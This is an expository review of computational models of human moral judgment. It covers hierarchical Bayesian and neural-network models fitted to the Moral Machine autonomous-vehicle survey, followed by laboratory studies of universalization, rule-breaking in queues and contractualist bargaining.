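Kim and colleagues kept this theory's weighting of principles and its hierarchical inference, but they had to change the principles. Moral Machine users have no family ties or friendships with the characters in the drawings and are not at risk in the crash, so the principles about self, kin and reciprocity do not apply. The survey also recorded people's choices but not how they grew up. Predicting these choices successfully therefore provides very little evidence about whether children learn values in the way the theory describes.

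The new principles are features of the characters and their circumstances. The model first represents an outcome as a list of 24 counts, covering the twenty characters and circumstances such as crossing on red. A matrix of zeros and ones then converts the counts into 18 features. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) lists them in its own version of the model: intervention, male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, legal and illegal. An elderly woman adds one to "old", "female" and "human", and three pedestrians crossing on red add three to "illegal". The model uses the weighted sum of the features as the utility in the logistic choice rule.

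Converting characters into features lets the model infer more from a few answers. When a user spares a female doctor, that choice gives the model some information about the user's attitude to women and to doctors generally. If every character had its own weight, the same choice would give information only about female doctors.

The model is additive and has no interactions between features, so sex makes the same difference to utility for every kind of character. In the Moral Machine's ranking of single characters, the girl came above the boy but the male doctor came above the female doctor, and no pair of weights for "male" and "female" can produce both orders.

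"Intervention" is the one feature that describes the action instead of the people. Its weight adds a fixed amount to the utility of swerving or subtracts one from it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggested a similar adjustment in an appendix, where they subtract from an action's utility if it breaks a moral rule.

Kim and colleagues present the weights as interpretable, but interpreting them requires some care because the features overlap. If all the people in a dilemma are recognisably men or women, adding 0.5 to the weights for "male" and "female" and subtracting 0.5 from the weight for "human" leaves the prediction unchanged. Researchers can therefore use answers to such dilemmas to estimate the difference between the "female" and "male" weights, but not the size of either weight, which depends largely on the prior.

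### How a group's answers inform one person's weights

The model assumes that the weights of each respondent come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, extended here to 18 dimensions:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w^g is the list of the group's average weights, and Σ^g is the covariance matrix of the weights across its members. The diagonal entries show how much members differ in the weight they give each feature. The other entries show which weights vary together, for instance whether people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly.

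The group averages and covariances are not known in advance, so they need priors too. Kim and colleagues centred the prior for the averages on zero, so the model starts with no expected group preference between, for example, the young and the old. Because this prior has the same covariance as the group, it has only as much influence as one extra respondent whose weights are all zero, which makes little difference with a hundred respondents.

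A simplified case with a single weight shows how the group affects the estimate for one person. Suppose the model has already learned that a group's weights on youth have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A new member, Ben, faces dilemmas that set one young person against one old person and are otherwise equal. Ben spares the old person every time. After n such answers, his most probable weight w satisfies

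w = 1 − nP

where P is the probability that he spares the young person, which the logistic choice rule gives for a utility difference of w.

| Ben's answers so far, all for the old | Estimated weight on youth | Predicted chance that he spares the young next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 8 | −1.06 | 26% |

Before Ben answers anything, the model treats him as a typical member. After two answers it gives even odds, and it treats him as someone who favours the old only after more answers. In a model that used Ben's answers alone, the best-fitting weight would be minus infinity, because his answers become more probable as his weight becomes more negative. After one answer, that model would assign probability 1 to Ben always sparing the old.

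The more alike the group's members are, the closer the model keeps its estimate for each person to the group average. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, Ben's two answers would lower his weight only to about 0.67, and the model would still predict a 66% chance that he spares the young. This is sensible if his answers were a slip or a whim, but if he really favours the old, the model will predict his choices poorly until he has answered more questions.

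The covariance matrix extends this to questions Ben has not answered. His two answers lowered his estimated weight on youth by 1. If the weights on youth and infancy have a correlation of 0.8 in his group and equal standard deviations, the model also lowers his estimated weight on infancy by 0.8, even though he has not yet seen a dilemma with a baby in it.

Kim and colleagues illustrated the full method with 99 randomly chosen respondents from Denmark, who had made 1,287 decisions. They estimated each person's weights, the group's averages and its covariance matrix, and the weights they show for three of the respondents differ visibly. The estimates depend heavily on the priors, because there are more unknown numbers (1,971) than decisions. The unknowns are 1,782 individual weights (18 for each person), 18 group averages and 171 distinct entries in the covariance matrix. The example therefore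 illustrates the method's output but is weak evidence about Danish morality.

### What the comparisons isolate

For the main test, Kim and colleagues took the first thirteen decisions of 10,000 randomly selected respondents, 130,000 in all, and drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from this pool. They fitted the model to eight decisions per person, which gave it 32 decisions for the smallest group and 1,024 for the largest. They then compared its predictions for the held-out decisions with those of three simpler models.

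| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights | Use of other people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each character and circumstance | One set for everybody | Pools all answers |
| Benchmark 2 | The 18 features | One set for everybody | Pools all answers |
| Benchmark 3 | The 18 features | A separate set for each person | None |
| Hierarchical model | The 18 features | A separate set for each person | Through the group's averages and covariances |

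As the groups grew, the hierarchical model and the two pooled benchmarks became more accurate. Benchmark 3 did not improve, which is expected because it does not use data from additional respondents to learn about existing ones.

The two pooled benchmarks differ only in whether they weigh characters or features, so the gap between them measures the benefit of abstraction. Kim and colleagues say the hierarchical model outperforms Benchmark 2 because it allows for individual differences, and outperforms Benchmark 3 because of its group hierarchy. But the hierarchical model is also the only one with covariances between weights, so neither comparison fully isolates the factor they credit. The test did not include a hierarchical model without covariances, which would have shown how much they contribute.

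Benchmark 3 is also easy to beat, since it has to estimate 18 weights from eight answers. A simple rule such as "save humans before pets, and otherwise save the larger group" would have been a more demanding comparison. Both preferences are strong in the survey as a whole, so the rule might predict a good share of the answers without any fitting.

The test also treated a random selection of users as one group, whatever their country, although the theory defines a group as a culture or country with its own norms. Kim and colleagues could have checked whether a Japanese respondent's answers are easier to predict from other Japanese respondents' answers than from a worldwide mixture. Without such a check, the test shows that information about other people helps predict a person's answers, but not that the model has found a community's norms. Estimating a group's average values also does not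 settle how to combine its members' judgements into one decision, which the paper leaves to other work.

### Response times

The website also recorded how long users took to answer, and Kim and colleagues used these response times to look for evidence of how people reach their judgements. Earlier research on simple choices had found that people decide more slowly when the evidence for the two options is closely balanced. If people weigh up features in moral dilemmas, they should take longer when the two options have nearly equal utilities.

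The analysis covered 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States. Kim and colleagues left out answers that took more than 120 seconds, since users could walk away and come back. After estimating each person's weights, they calculated the probability p that the person would swerve in each dilemma. They measured the certainty of the decision as |p − 0.5|, which is zero when both choices are equally likely and close to 0.5 when one is almost certain. Respondents answered faster, on average, when certainty was higher.

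In the abstract of their conference paper, Kim and colleagues accordingly claim that the model can predict how difficult a dilemma is. The claim seems reasonable about the direction of the relationship, but the paper gives no statistic for its strength. The paper also mentions no adjustment for how complicated the drawings were, and a picture of one man and one cat is quick to take in as well as easy to decide.

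Response times are much weaker evidence that people add up weighted features. Someone who follows the rule "always save humans before pets", and has to stop and think whenever it does not apply, will answer quickly in just the cases where a weighing model assigns a large difference in utility. Any model that distinguishes one-sided dilemmas from evenly balanced ones should predict a similar pattern, whatever decision process it assumes.

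Response times may be useful for estimating weights. A choice alone shows only which option a person preferred, but a quick choice suggests that the preference was strong. Kim's 2018 master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, treats response times as a third aid to rapid inference, alongside abstract features and the link between individual and group.

### When a group does not form a bell curve

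A normal distribution has one peak, with most people near the average and few far from it. Moral values may not be distributed this way. If half of a group cares a great deal about whether pedestrians obey the signals and the other half doesn't care at all, the average lies in the middle. The model would pull its estimate for a person with few answers towards that average, a view that no member of the group holds.

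Wiedeman and colleagues tested how much the shape of the weights' distribution matters by simulating respondents whose weights they knew. They based the averages and covariances roughly on the Danish estimates and created one normal population and five skewed to different degrees. They gave the hierarchical model the true averages and covariances, so its only disadvantage was that it assumed the weights were normally distributed. They compared it with a neural network, a flexible model that learns its own formula from examples, trained on up to 2,000 simulated people. The network predicted better when the weights were not normally distributed.

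Oddly, the network did so by relying on the group alone. Giving it eight answers from the person whose choices it had to predict made no significant difference. In these simulations, then, assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of weights could reduce the model's accuracy by more than accounting for individuals improved it. Whether this happens with real respondents depends on how skewed their weights are, which can't be determined from a simulation.

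Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, suspects that Kim and colleagues chose normal priors mainly for convenience. Priors matter most when each person supplies little data, and the model is designed for such cases. Sivill also reports that the model's predictions improved when its prior expressed deontological principles, which concern duties and prohibitions.

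Sivill doubted that people took an online game seriously and therefore used laboratory data that Faulhaber and colleagues had collected in Germany. In that virtual-reality study, 201 participants drove a car towards obstacles and had to choose a lane. The people at risk included a boy, a middle-aged man, an old man, a kneeling man and sometimes the driver. This allowed the model to include a weight for self-preservation again, which could not be estimated from the Moral Machine data.

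The adapted model predicted 82% of choices correctly. This is encouraging for the general method, because the participants had to steer instead of clicking on a drawing. The 82% is hard to judge, though, because a driver who just hits as few people as possible may be easy to predict. Kim and colleagues had proposed using weights learned from one kind of dilemma to predict answers to another. Sivill estimated new weights from the driving data, so we cannot tell from the 82% whether weights learned from the Moral Machine would carry over to driving.

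## Using a neural network to find what a simple model misses

The 82% accuracy of Sivill's driving model was hard to judge because nobody knew how predictable those choices were. A neural network trained on enough answers can roughly estimate that predictability and help locate a simpler model's mistakes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) turned this idea into a procedure for improving psychological models in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* and tried it on the Moral Machine data.

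The researchers first fit a neural network and a readable model, whose weights a person can inspect, to the same answers. They find the dilemmas on which the two models' predictions differ most, work out what these dilemmas have in common, and add a feature for it to the readable model. They then refit the readable model and repeat the process until it predicts about as well as the network. "Regret", a term from machine learning, here refers to errors that a better model would have avoided.

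### Why the network and not the answers

In a large survey, many of the biggest differences between a model's predictions and people's answers are due to chance, so looking at the biggest differences is an unreliable way to find the model's faults. Suppose that 20% of all people would swerve in each of 100,000 dilemmas, and that 100 users answer each one. The observed share will typically differ from the true one by about 4 percentage points, but in roughly 270 dilemmas it will differ by more than 12. Those 270 will appear near the top of any list of the model's worst errors, even if the model predicts their true shares exactly.

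The same point in algebra: for a given dilemma, let f be the true share of people who would choose an option, g the readable model's prediction, and y the observed share. The observed share equals f plus some noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². Then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

where E stands for an average over dilemmas. The first term on the right is the model's real error, which the researchers want to find. The second is noise, which no improvement to the model can remove.

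Now put the network's prediction n in place of the answers, and call the network's own error e = n − f. The equation becomes

E[(n − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)e] + E[e²]

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network is the better guide when the last two terms add up to less than σ². If the network misses the true share by about 2 percentage points and its errors are unrelated to the readable model's, the two terms add up to about 4 squared percentage points, compared with 16 for the noise in the example. More data makes e smaller, so a large enough dataset should satisfy the condition.

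Because the middle term can be negative, the condition can hold even when comparing the two models would reveal nothing. This would happen if the network made exactly the same mistakes as the readable model, since the two would then agree everywhere. Nobody can calculate these terms for real data, because f is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues trusted the network once it predicted held-out answers better than the readable model did. This rules out identical mistakes, though the two could still share some.

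Their main example is a dilemma in which the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The readable model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers then looked up 44 similar dilemmas, which set the same kinds of humans against an equal number of pets with no crossing signal, and found that between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans.

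Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the data for this dilemma are noisy, and they are surely right to disregard them. But if 17% of people would kill the humans, the share among 649 independent respondents would have a standard error of only 1.5 points, so the kind of chance noise in the equations could not push it to 99.4%. A recording fault, or somebody submitting the same answer repeatedly, seems more likely. The network is still useful here because it learns from many dilemmas at once, so one corrupted dilemma hardly affects it. For the same reason, it would probably miss a real exception that occurred in only one dilemma.

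### Rules, values and both

The researchers used 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their readable models all give each group a value and use the logistic choice rule to turn the difference between the two values into a choice probability, but differ in how they calculate the values.

One model has a weight for each of the twenty characters and adds up the weights of everyone in the group. Another ignores who the pedestrians are and applies two penalties, one if saving the group requires the car to swerve and one if the group is crossing illegally. A hybrid model does both and has 22 weights.

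Agrawal and colleagues call the adding-up model "utilitarian" and the rule-based one "deontological". The first label is rather loose, since a utilitarian would normally count everyone's interests equally, whereas this model can value a girl above an old man. In a preliminary study of about 12.5 million decisions, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), they also tested a model that gave every character equal weight, which predicted only 57.1% of choices.

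The neural network has three layers of 32 units and over 3,000 adjustable numbers. It receives the same information as the hybrid model but can combine it in any way. The researchers trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so no model could memorise the answer to a test dilemma.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 63.0% | |
| Added-up values only | 71.9% | |
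| Hybrid of rules and values | 75.6% | 3.7 points over values only |
| Hybrid plus the survey's six dimensions | 76.0% | 0.4 |
| Plus finer contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% | 0.4 |
| Plus two-way combinations with signals and the car's path | 76.4% | 0.0 |
| Plus three-way combinations (final readable model) | 76.8% | 0.4 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | |
| Ceiling | 80.4% | |

Most of the accuracy comes from the simple hybrid. It is 3.7 points more accurate than the values alone and 12.6 points more accurate than the two rules alone. The four rounds of correction add 1.2 points in total. Some of the errors they fix are large, but those errors occur in a small share of the dilemmas.

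The ceiling is the accuracy of predicting the majority answer to each dilemma, measured on the same data used to find that majority. This overestimates the limit, because the prediction is always correct for a dilemma that was answered only once. The real limit probably lies between 76.8% and 80.4%. It applies only to models that use information about the dilemma but not the person, so a model with individual weights, like that of Kim and colleagues, could in principle exceed it.

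### What the researchers added

In one dilemma from the preliminary study, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path, and the car could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of users saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the readable model predicted 41%, because its penalties for jaywalking and swerving together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The researchers found the same mistake in other dilemmas with humans on one side and animals on the other, so they added a feature that favours the humans in all such cases.

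The researchers found another group of mistakes in dilemmas about age. When the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy, 11% of users saved the man, while the readable model predicted 42%. Both groups of mistakes matched dimensions that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the survey, so the researchers added all six dimensions at once.

A person still has to spot such patterns by eye. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call this the "method of staring" and propose having a language model do it instead. The language model reads a list of the readable model's errors and rewrites that model's code. After five rounds on a task about choosing between products, the best rewritten model fitted people's choices about as well as the large reference network. They have not shown that this works for moral dilemmas, where it may be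 harder to say what a group of errors has in common.

Trying every combination of the original inputs does not work well. Agrawal and colleagues gave a statistical selection procedure all pairs and triples of the hybrid model's features, 1,562 in total. It kept 181 of them and reached 75.8%, slightly less than the hybrid with six hand-picked additions. No combination of two or three inputs can identify a dilemma as "humans against animals", because that requires checking every character on both sides.

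The final model is only partly readable, because learning how it treats dogs requires adding up many of its 211 weights. The weight for a dog (0.333) is almost the same as the weight for a man (0.339) because other features capture people's preference for humans. These are the feature for humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034, and several features that combine it with signals and the car's path.

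Models with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. In one dilemma with 175 respondents, 27% chose to kill the group on the left. The network predicted 28%, and the final readable model predicted 56%.

### Three experiments

A search through millions of answers can turn up patterns peculiar to one dataset, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on new people. They recruited 2,086 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and preregistered the study by recording their predictions and planned tests in advance. Each participant answered 28 dilemmas. Fourteen tested the hypotheses, nine added variety and five checked attention by offering a choice between killing everyone and saving everyone. The researchers excluded anyone who more than once chose to kill everyone.

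Participants chose whether to save a dog or a man, who was either a criminal, homeless, old or ordinary. The researchers varied the crossing signal and which of the two was in the car's path. Depending on these conditions, participants saved the criminal in 63% to 78% of cases and the other men in 79% to 91%. They saved the criminal less often in all eighteen comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant.

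Agrawal and colleagues say that people "dehumanize" criminals by denying them the protection that other humans have against animals. That is a strong reading of these results, since most participants still saved the criminal in every condition, although Moral Machine users did so in only 37% to 56% of comparable cases. People would also save criminals less often if they just valued them less than other humans. The argument that more is involved is that the researchers had to add a special feature to their model for choices between criminals and animals, even though criminals already had their own weight.

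**Children crossing illegally.** Some dilemmas set a child against an old adult, and others added another adult to each side. In a model that adds up values, the two extra adults cancel out. They roughly did in the Moral Machine data, unless the child was crossing illegally. When a jaywalking boy was in the car's path, 64% of users saved him if he was alone, but only 52% saved his side if an adult was crossing with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for not knowing better, but do not excuse the adult.

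Penalizing each jaywalker separately, as the model of Kim and colleagues does, would not explain this. It would also predict that people are more likely to save the young side when the old adult is jaywalking with a companion, but there is no such increase in the data.

The researchers predicted a difference in the four comparisons with a jaywalking child and none in the other eight. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, but the one for a girl in the car's path was not (p = 0.152, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect). One of the other eight comparisons also showed a difference, for a boy crossing legally in the car's path (p = 0.013).

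Eight such tests will produce at least one false positive about a third of the time, so the unexpected difference is not a serious problem. The evidence from the successful predictions is not very strong either. The differences were 6 to 8 points, roughly half as large as in the Moral Machine data, and two of the three p-values (0.024 and 0.030) would not be significant after a standard correction for making twelve comparisons. The headings in the supplementary table also give the higher survival rates to children accompanied by an adult, which is the opposite of what the researchers write in the article. The headings are probably swapped, but if they are correct, the experiment contradicts the hypothesis.

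The last experiment tested whether people treat a pedestrian at a crossing without a signal as halfway between lawful and unlawful, using dilemmas that set men against women and large people against athletes. They did for women and athletes, the groups that users tended to favour. When a woman was in the car's path and there was no signal, 55% saved her, close to the 50% average of the lawful and unlawful cases. When a man was in the car's path, only 14% saved him without a signal, compared with an average of 25% in the other two cases. The results matched all eight predictions, four that the no-signal rate would differ from the average and four that it would not.

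Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that participants use the missing signal as an excuse to assume that the less valued person was probably breaking the law. But the logistic choice rule can produce this pattern without any such bias. Suppose that a lawful crossing raises the utility of saving somebody by 1.7 and an unlawful one lowers it by 1.7. If the chance of being saved is 50% without a signal, it becomes 85% for a lawful crossing and 15% for an unlawful one, which average 50%. If it is 14% without a signal, it becomes 47% and 3%, which average 25%, as in the experiment.

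The researchers found the asymmetry while correcting a model that already used the logistic rule, so the rule may not fully explain it. However, that model initially gave signals the same weight in every kind of dilemma. If signals matter more in choices between a man and a woman than in choices between a child and an old person, the model would make errors of this sort even if nobody was looking for excuses.

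### Inspecting a small transformer

Researchers can also make a model readable by keeping the network small enough to examine. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only 104,000 adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of 46 items, 23 for each outcome. Each item encodes a character or circumstance, how many there are, and which outcome they belong to. Two layers process the list, each with two "attention heads", which combine information from different items.

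Goel and colleagues used 5.4 million Moral Machine decisions by people who had completed the optional survey, and held back 1.7 million unique scenarios for testing. The network predicted 77.1% of these correctly. A version with three layers and twice as many heads reached 77.5%, and one with half as many numbers per item reached 76.5%. Agrawal and colleagues' network reached 76.8%, but on different data, so the small difference is weak evidence that the newer network is better. Still, two quite different kinds of network have now levelled off at about 77%, which suggests that a model without information about the respondent cannot do much better.

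To see what the network had learned, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and estimated how each character's presence changed its output. A pregnant woman raised the probability of favouring her side by 0.12 and a baby in a stroller by 0.11, while a criminal lowered it by 0.10 and an old woman by 0.06. Ordinary men and women made almost no difference. Awad and colleagues had obtained broadly the same ranking by counting answers.

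Goel and colleagues inspected the network's layers and found that attention in the first tracked its bias against criminals, while attention in the second tracked its preference for humans over animals. They infer that the network recognises a criminal from a single item but must compare several to tell humans from animals. This is plausible, but their measure is based on correlations, so it does not establish that either layer causes the bias.

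They also searched the second layer for the units that compute which side is worth more, and found a set of 45 out of 256. They defined a side's worth as the sum of its characters' weights, which they had extracted from the network. The complete network agreed with these sums in 92.1% of real scenarios, and still agreed in 90.8% after they switched off the 45 units. So the units contribute a little, but the network evidently does most of the calculation elsewhere or can do it in more than one way. The 92.1% agreement is perhaps more interesting, because it means that even a transformer mostly behaves as if it were adding up characters.

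### Contrasts in people's minds or in the survey

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the first correction helped because people notice what kind of dilemma they face. Nobody told Moral Machine users that some dilemmas were about age and others about species, yet adding these categories improved the readable model.

Moral Machine users may well have been judging by categories such as age, but the survey made these categories hard to miss because almost every dilemma centred on one of them. People who see many such contrasts in a row may start to treat "young against old" as a question in its own right. They might not do so in a traffic accident, or in a survey with more varied groups.

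The categories could improve the model even if nobody thinks in terms of them. In the number dilemmas, the weight for a girl reflects how much it matters to add a girl to a group, whereas in the age dilemmas it reflects how much it matters to replace an old woman with a girl. If people care less about an additional person than about such a replacement, no single weight for girls will fit both kinds of dilemma. A feature that marks the age dilemmas would correct the error, but it would do so by compensating for the model's assumption that the values of individuals can be added together.

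The neural network cannot settle this question because it was trained on the same survey. When the researchers added the six categories as inputs, the network improved on small datasets but not on large ones, so with enough data it could evidently learn equivalent information without them. This confirms that the pattern is in the data, but not what caused it. The follow-up experiments used new participants, but they do not settle the question either because the researchers built the dilemmas with the Moral Machine website's design tool.

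The one fully random dilemma in each session could be a better test. Researchers could fit the model to the designed dilemmas, then check whether the age feature still helps when a random dilemma puts only young people on one side and only old people on the other. They could also run a new experiment that starts with five children against five old people and exchanges one person at a time. If people simply add up values, support for the side with more children should decline gradually with each exchange. If they respond to the contrast between all young and all old, support should drop sharply after the first exchange.

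## Laboratory experiments on rules, universalization and agreement

The models fitted to Moral Machine data, including the hybrid of rules and values, start from who lives and who dies in a single crash. But many everyday judgements concern acts that make no such difference. For example, many people think it is wrong not to vote, even though one missing vote almost never changes a national election. A model that adds up the consequences of staying at home would include almost no harm from the missing vote.

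Psychologists study these judgements with short stories, changing one fact and keeping the rest the same. Their samples are far smaller than the Moral Machine's, but the psychologists can write stories for which two theories predict different verdicts.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people sometimes judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which they call universalization. The judgment depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it permissible. For example, society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one is not wrong, because most people don't want to even though they are free to.

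The researchers tested the idea on what they call threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. One vacationer, John, wants to use it. In the first version, nobody else is interested. In the second, the other nineteen would like to use it but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he would do no harm by using it.

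Among 608 participants, 76% of those who read the low-interest version found John's action acceptable, compared with 44% who read the high-interest version.

The model uses the logistic curve again, but compares two imagined worlds:

P = 1/(1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

P is the probability that a person judges the act acceptable, n is the number of people who would do it if they felt free to, and U(n) is the whole group's utility if all n of them did. The number τ sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the judgement, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference.

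Suppose that the fish survive six users but not seven, that survival has a utility of 0 and extinction −1, and that τ is 1.39 and β is −1.15. If only John is interested, U(0) − U(1) = 0 and P = 1/(1 + e^(−1.15)), or 76%. If twenty people are interested, including John, U(0) − U(20) = 1, the exponent is 0.24, and P is 44%. The values of τ and β were chosen to match the experiment, and two adjustable numbers can fit any two percentages. Testing the model requires checking whether the same values predict other cases, and whether rival models do so as well.

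In an outcome-based model, the acceptability of John's action depends only on what will happen if he acts. In a pessimistic version, everyone who is interested goes ahead, so John's hook matters only if it is the one that pushes fishing past what the lake can sustain. With the same τ and β, the models predict the following acceptance rates.

| Others interested | Users needed to wipe out the fish | Universalization | Actual outcome | Pessimistic outcome |
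|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 6 | 7 | 44% | 76% | 44% |
| 19 | 7 | 44% | 76% | 76% |
| 6 | 10 | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Only universalization predicts the drop when all nineteen others are interested. A model in which people apply existing rules also fails, because John's community has no rule about hooks.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants were applying a local norm. Participants may have reasoned that if nineteen people want the hook and refrain, they must think using it is wrong, and that John should respect that. In a new pair of stories, the other vacationers refrain because they are attached to traditional fishing, and they know nothing of any danger to the fish. When the fish would die out if more than five people used the hook, 51% of participants accepted John's action, compared with 93% when no number of users could harm the fish. The norm was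 the same in both stories, so it cannot explain the difference.

Free-riding might explain why participants objected to John using the hook. He can profit from it only because the others hold back, and 56% of participants who read the high-interest story agreed that "unfair" was a convincing explanation of what was wrong (86% said the same of "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad"). A further experiment provides evidence against the free-riding explanation, though it was designed to find out whose welfare people consider. In it, John runs a tour boat, and the new product is a motor oil that kills the fish if too many people use it. He loses nothing if the fish die, so he gains nothing from the others' restraint. Acceptance of his using the oil still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen were interested in it too.

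### How many people universalize

To locate the drop more precisely, Levine and colleagues asked each participant about six levels of interest, from none of the other nineteen vacationers to all of them. For some participants the harm began at four users and was complete at seven, and for others it began at ten and was complete at thirteen. Acceptance fell fastest where the number of interested people passed the threshold in the participant's version, and the same values of τ and β fitted both versions.

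However, the researchers fitted the model only to the 27% of participants whose answers varied. Another 55% accepted John's action every time, and 18% rejected it every time. Selecting people whose answers vary makes it easier to find a pattern, although it doesn't guarantee that their answers will change at the threshold. Half of the 700 people recruited had failed the control questions, many of which checked that they accepted the story's premises. So universalization seems to describe about a quarter of attentive readers, in a story written to bring it out. Levine and colleagues say it is one mechanism among several and not the dominant one.

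They also looked for universalization in children aged 4 to 11, using stories such as one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to say this was okay when no other child wanted a stone than when others did (p = 0.009). The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had placed such reasoning at the last stage of moral development, which he thought people reached only with training in philosophy. The new evidence against his view is modest, since 143 of the 180 children who judged both versions gave the same answer twice. Another 26 changed their answer in the expected direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

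### When may somebody jump the queue?

The fishing stories involve situations that have no rule yet, but usually a rule exists and people have to decide whether a particular case is an exception. Mikhail's moral grammar applies fixed rules and does not explain why a good reason can suspend one.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They gave 301 people stories set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, with 25 reasons for going to the front. At the deli, one customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, one wants a second soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. Participants said whether cutting was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off the person cutting and various people in the line would be, and how things would go if everyone in that situation cut.

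Acceptance varied by degrees across the 25 reasons. If people had applied a flat ban on cutting in line, acceptance would have been low for every reason. If they had made one exception, for people who don't want the main service, acceptance would have fallen into two clear levels. Awad and colleagues conclude that people do more than apply a simple rule. This is probably true but does not quite follow, because each participant answered only yes or no. If everyone applied the rule with one exception but disagreed about what counts as the main service, the averages would also vary by degrees.

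The rating for "everyone in this situation" correlated most strongly with the verdicts. This is suggestive, but the ratings were correlated with one another and came from the same people who gave the verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting made no detectable difference, which is surprising because one of the people cutting was about to be sick. Ratings of this benefit hardly depended on the reason for cutting, so participants may have thought the question was about the value of getting ahead in line.

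Awad and colleagues arranged their results as a network with three layers. The facts of the scenario influence a person's evaluations, such as the harm to those waiting, and the evaluations influence the verdict. A direct link from the facts to the verdict represents a quick judgement by rule. The researchers drew such a link for location because people judged cutting in line at the airport differently from cutting at the deli or the bathroom. But their test compared only the verdicts, so the difference could also have come from people's evaluations. They built the network from significance tests and report no out-of-sample accuracy for it, so we cannot compare its predictive accuracy with that of the Moral Machine models.

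All these participants had help with universalizing, since the fishing stories included how many users would kill the fish and participants in the queue study had to say what would happen if everyone cut. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) gave no such help in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*. Their participants watched short clips of a game in which eight figures queue to fetch water and one leaves the line to go straight for it. On some of the 39 maps, the water is easy enough to reach that everyone could leave the line without trouble, while on others a narrow path would jam if everyone did.

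For each map, Kwon and colleagues simulated what would happen if all eight figures took the shortest route to the water, replanning after each step, and averaged five runs. They also calculated how the one person who left the line affected total waiting time, equality and the people he delayed. On one map he reduces total waiting time and increases equality while barely delaying anyone, but participants still judged him to be in the wrong, as would be expected if they imagined everyone doing the same and foresaw the jam. Across the maps, they found that both the imagined and the actual consequences influenced the 49 participants' judgements.

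*How universal is universalization?*, a preprint on a cross-country study, points out that the evidence for universalization in rule-breaking comes from English-speaking residents of the United States. Findings about queues are particularly risky to generalise because queuing customs differ so much.

### What the affected people would agree to

The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* treats universalization as one form of contractualist reasoning, because asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do something is close to asking what everyone could agree to. Contractualist moral theories hold that whether an act is right depends on the agreement of the people it affects, usually a hypothetical agreement under fair conditions.

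Another form is virtual bargaining, in which a person imagines the negotiation the parties would have if they could talk. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employee who must file a progress report by five on Friday but has spent the day helping her supervisor through a crisis. She can be fairly sure that the supervisor would agree to a late report. The researchers used deliberately strange stories so that participants could not have judgements ready in advance. In one, a stranger offers a man money to alter his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. They report that imagined bargaining sometimes accounts for participants' answers, while neither rules nor calculations of total benefit can.

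Bargaining and maximizing total benefit give different results even in very simple cases. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is largest, at $20, if the second person gets everything, but the first would never agree to that. A standard theory of bargaining, developed by the mathematician John Nash, predicts the division with the largest product of the two gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. Each person then receives five tokens, for a total of $15.

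According to the article's wider theory, moral thinking aims at agreement of this kind. Since people can't negotiate every decision, they save effort by settling on reusable standards and by simulating the bargaining in their heads. On this view, following a rule and comparing total benefits are both low-effort approximations to a negotiated agreement, and people should abandon a rule when it departs too far from what the parties would accept. "Resource-rational" refers to this trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes.

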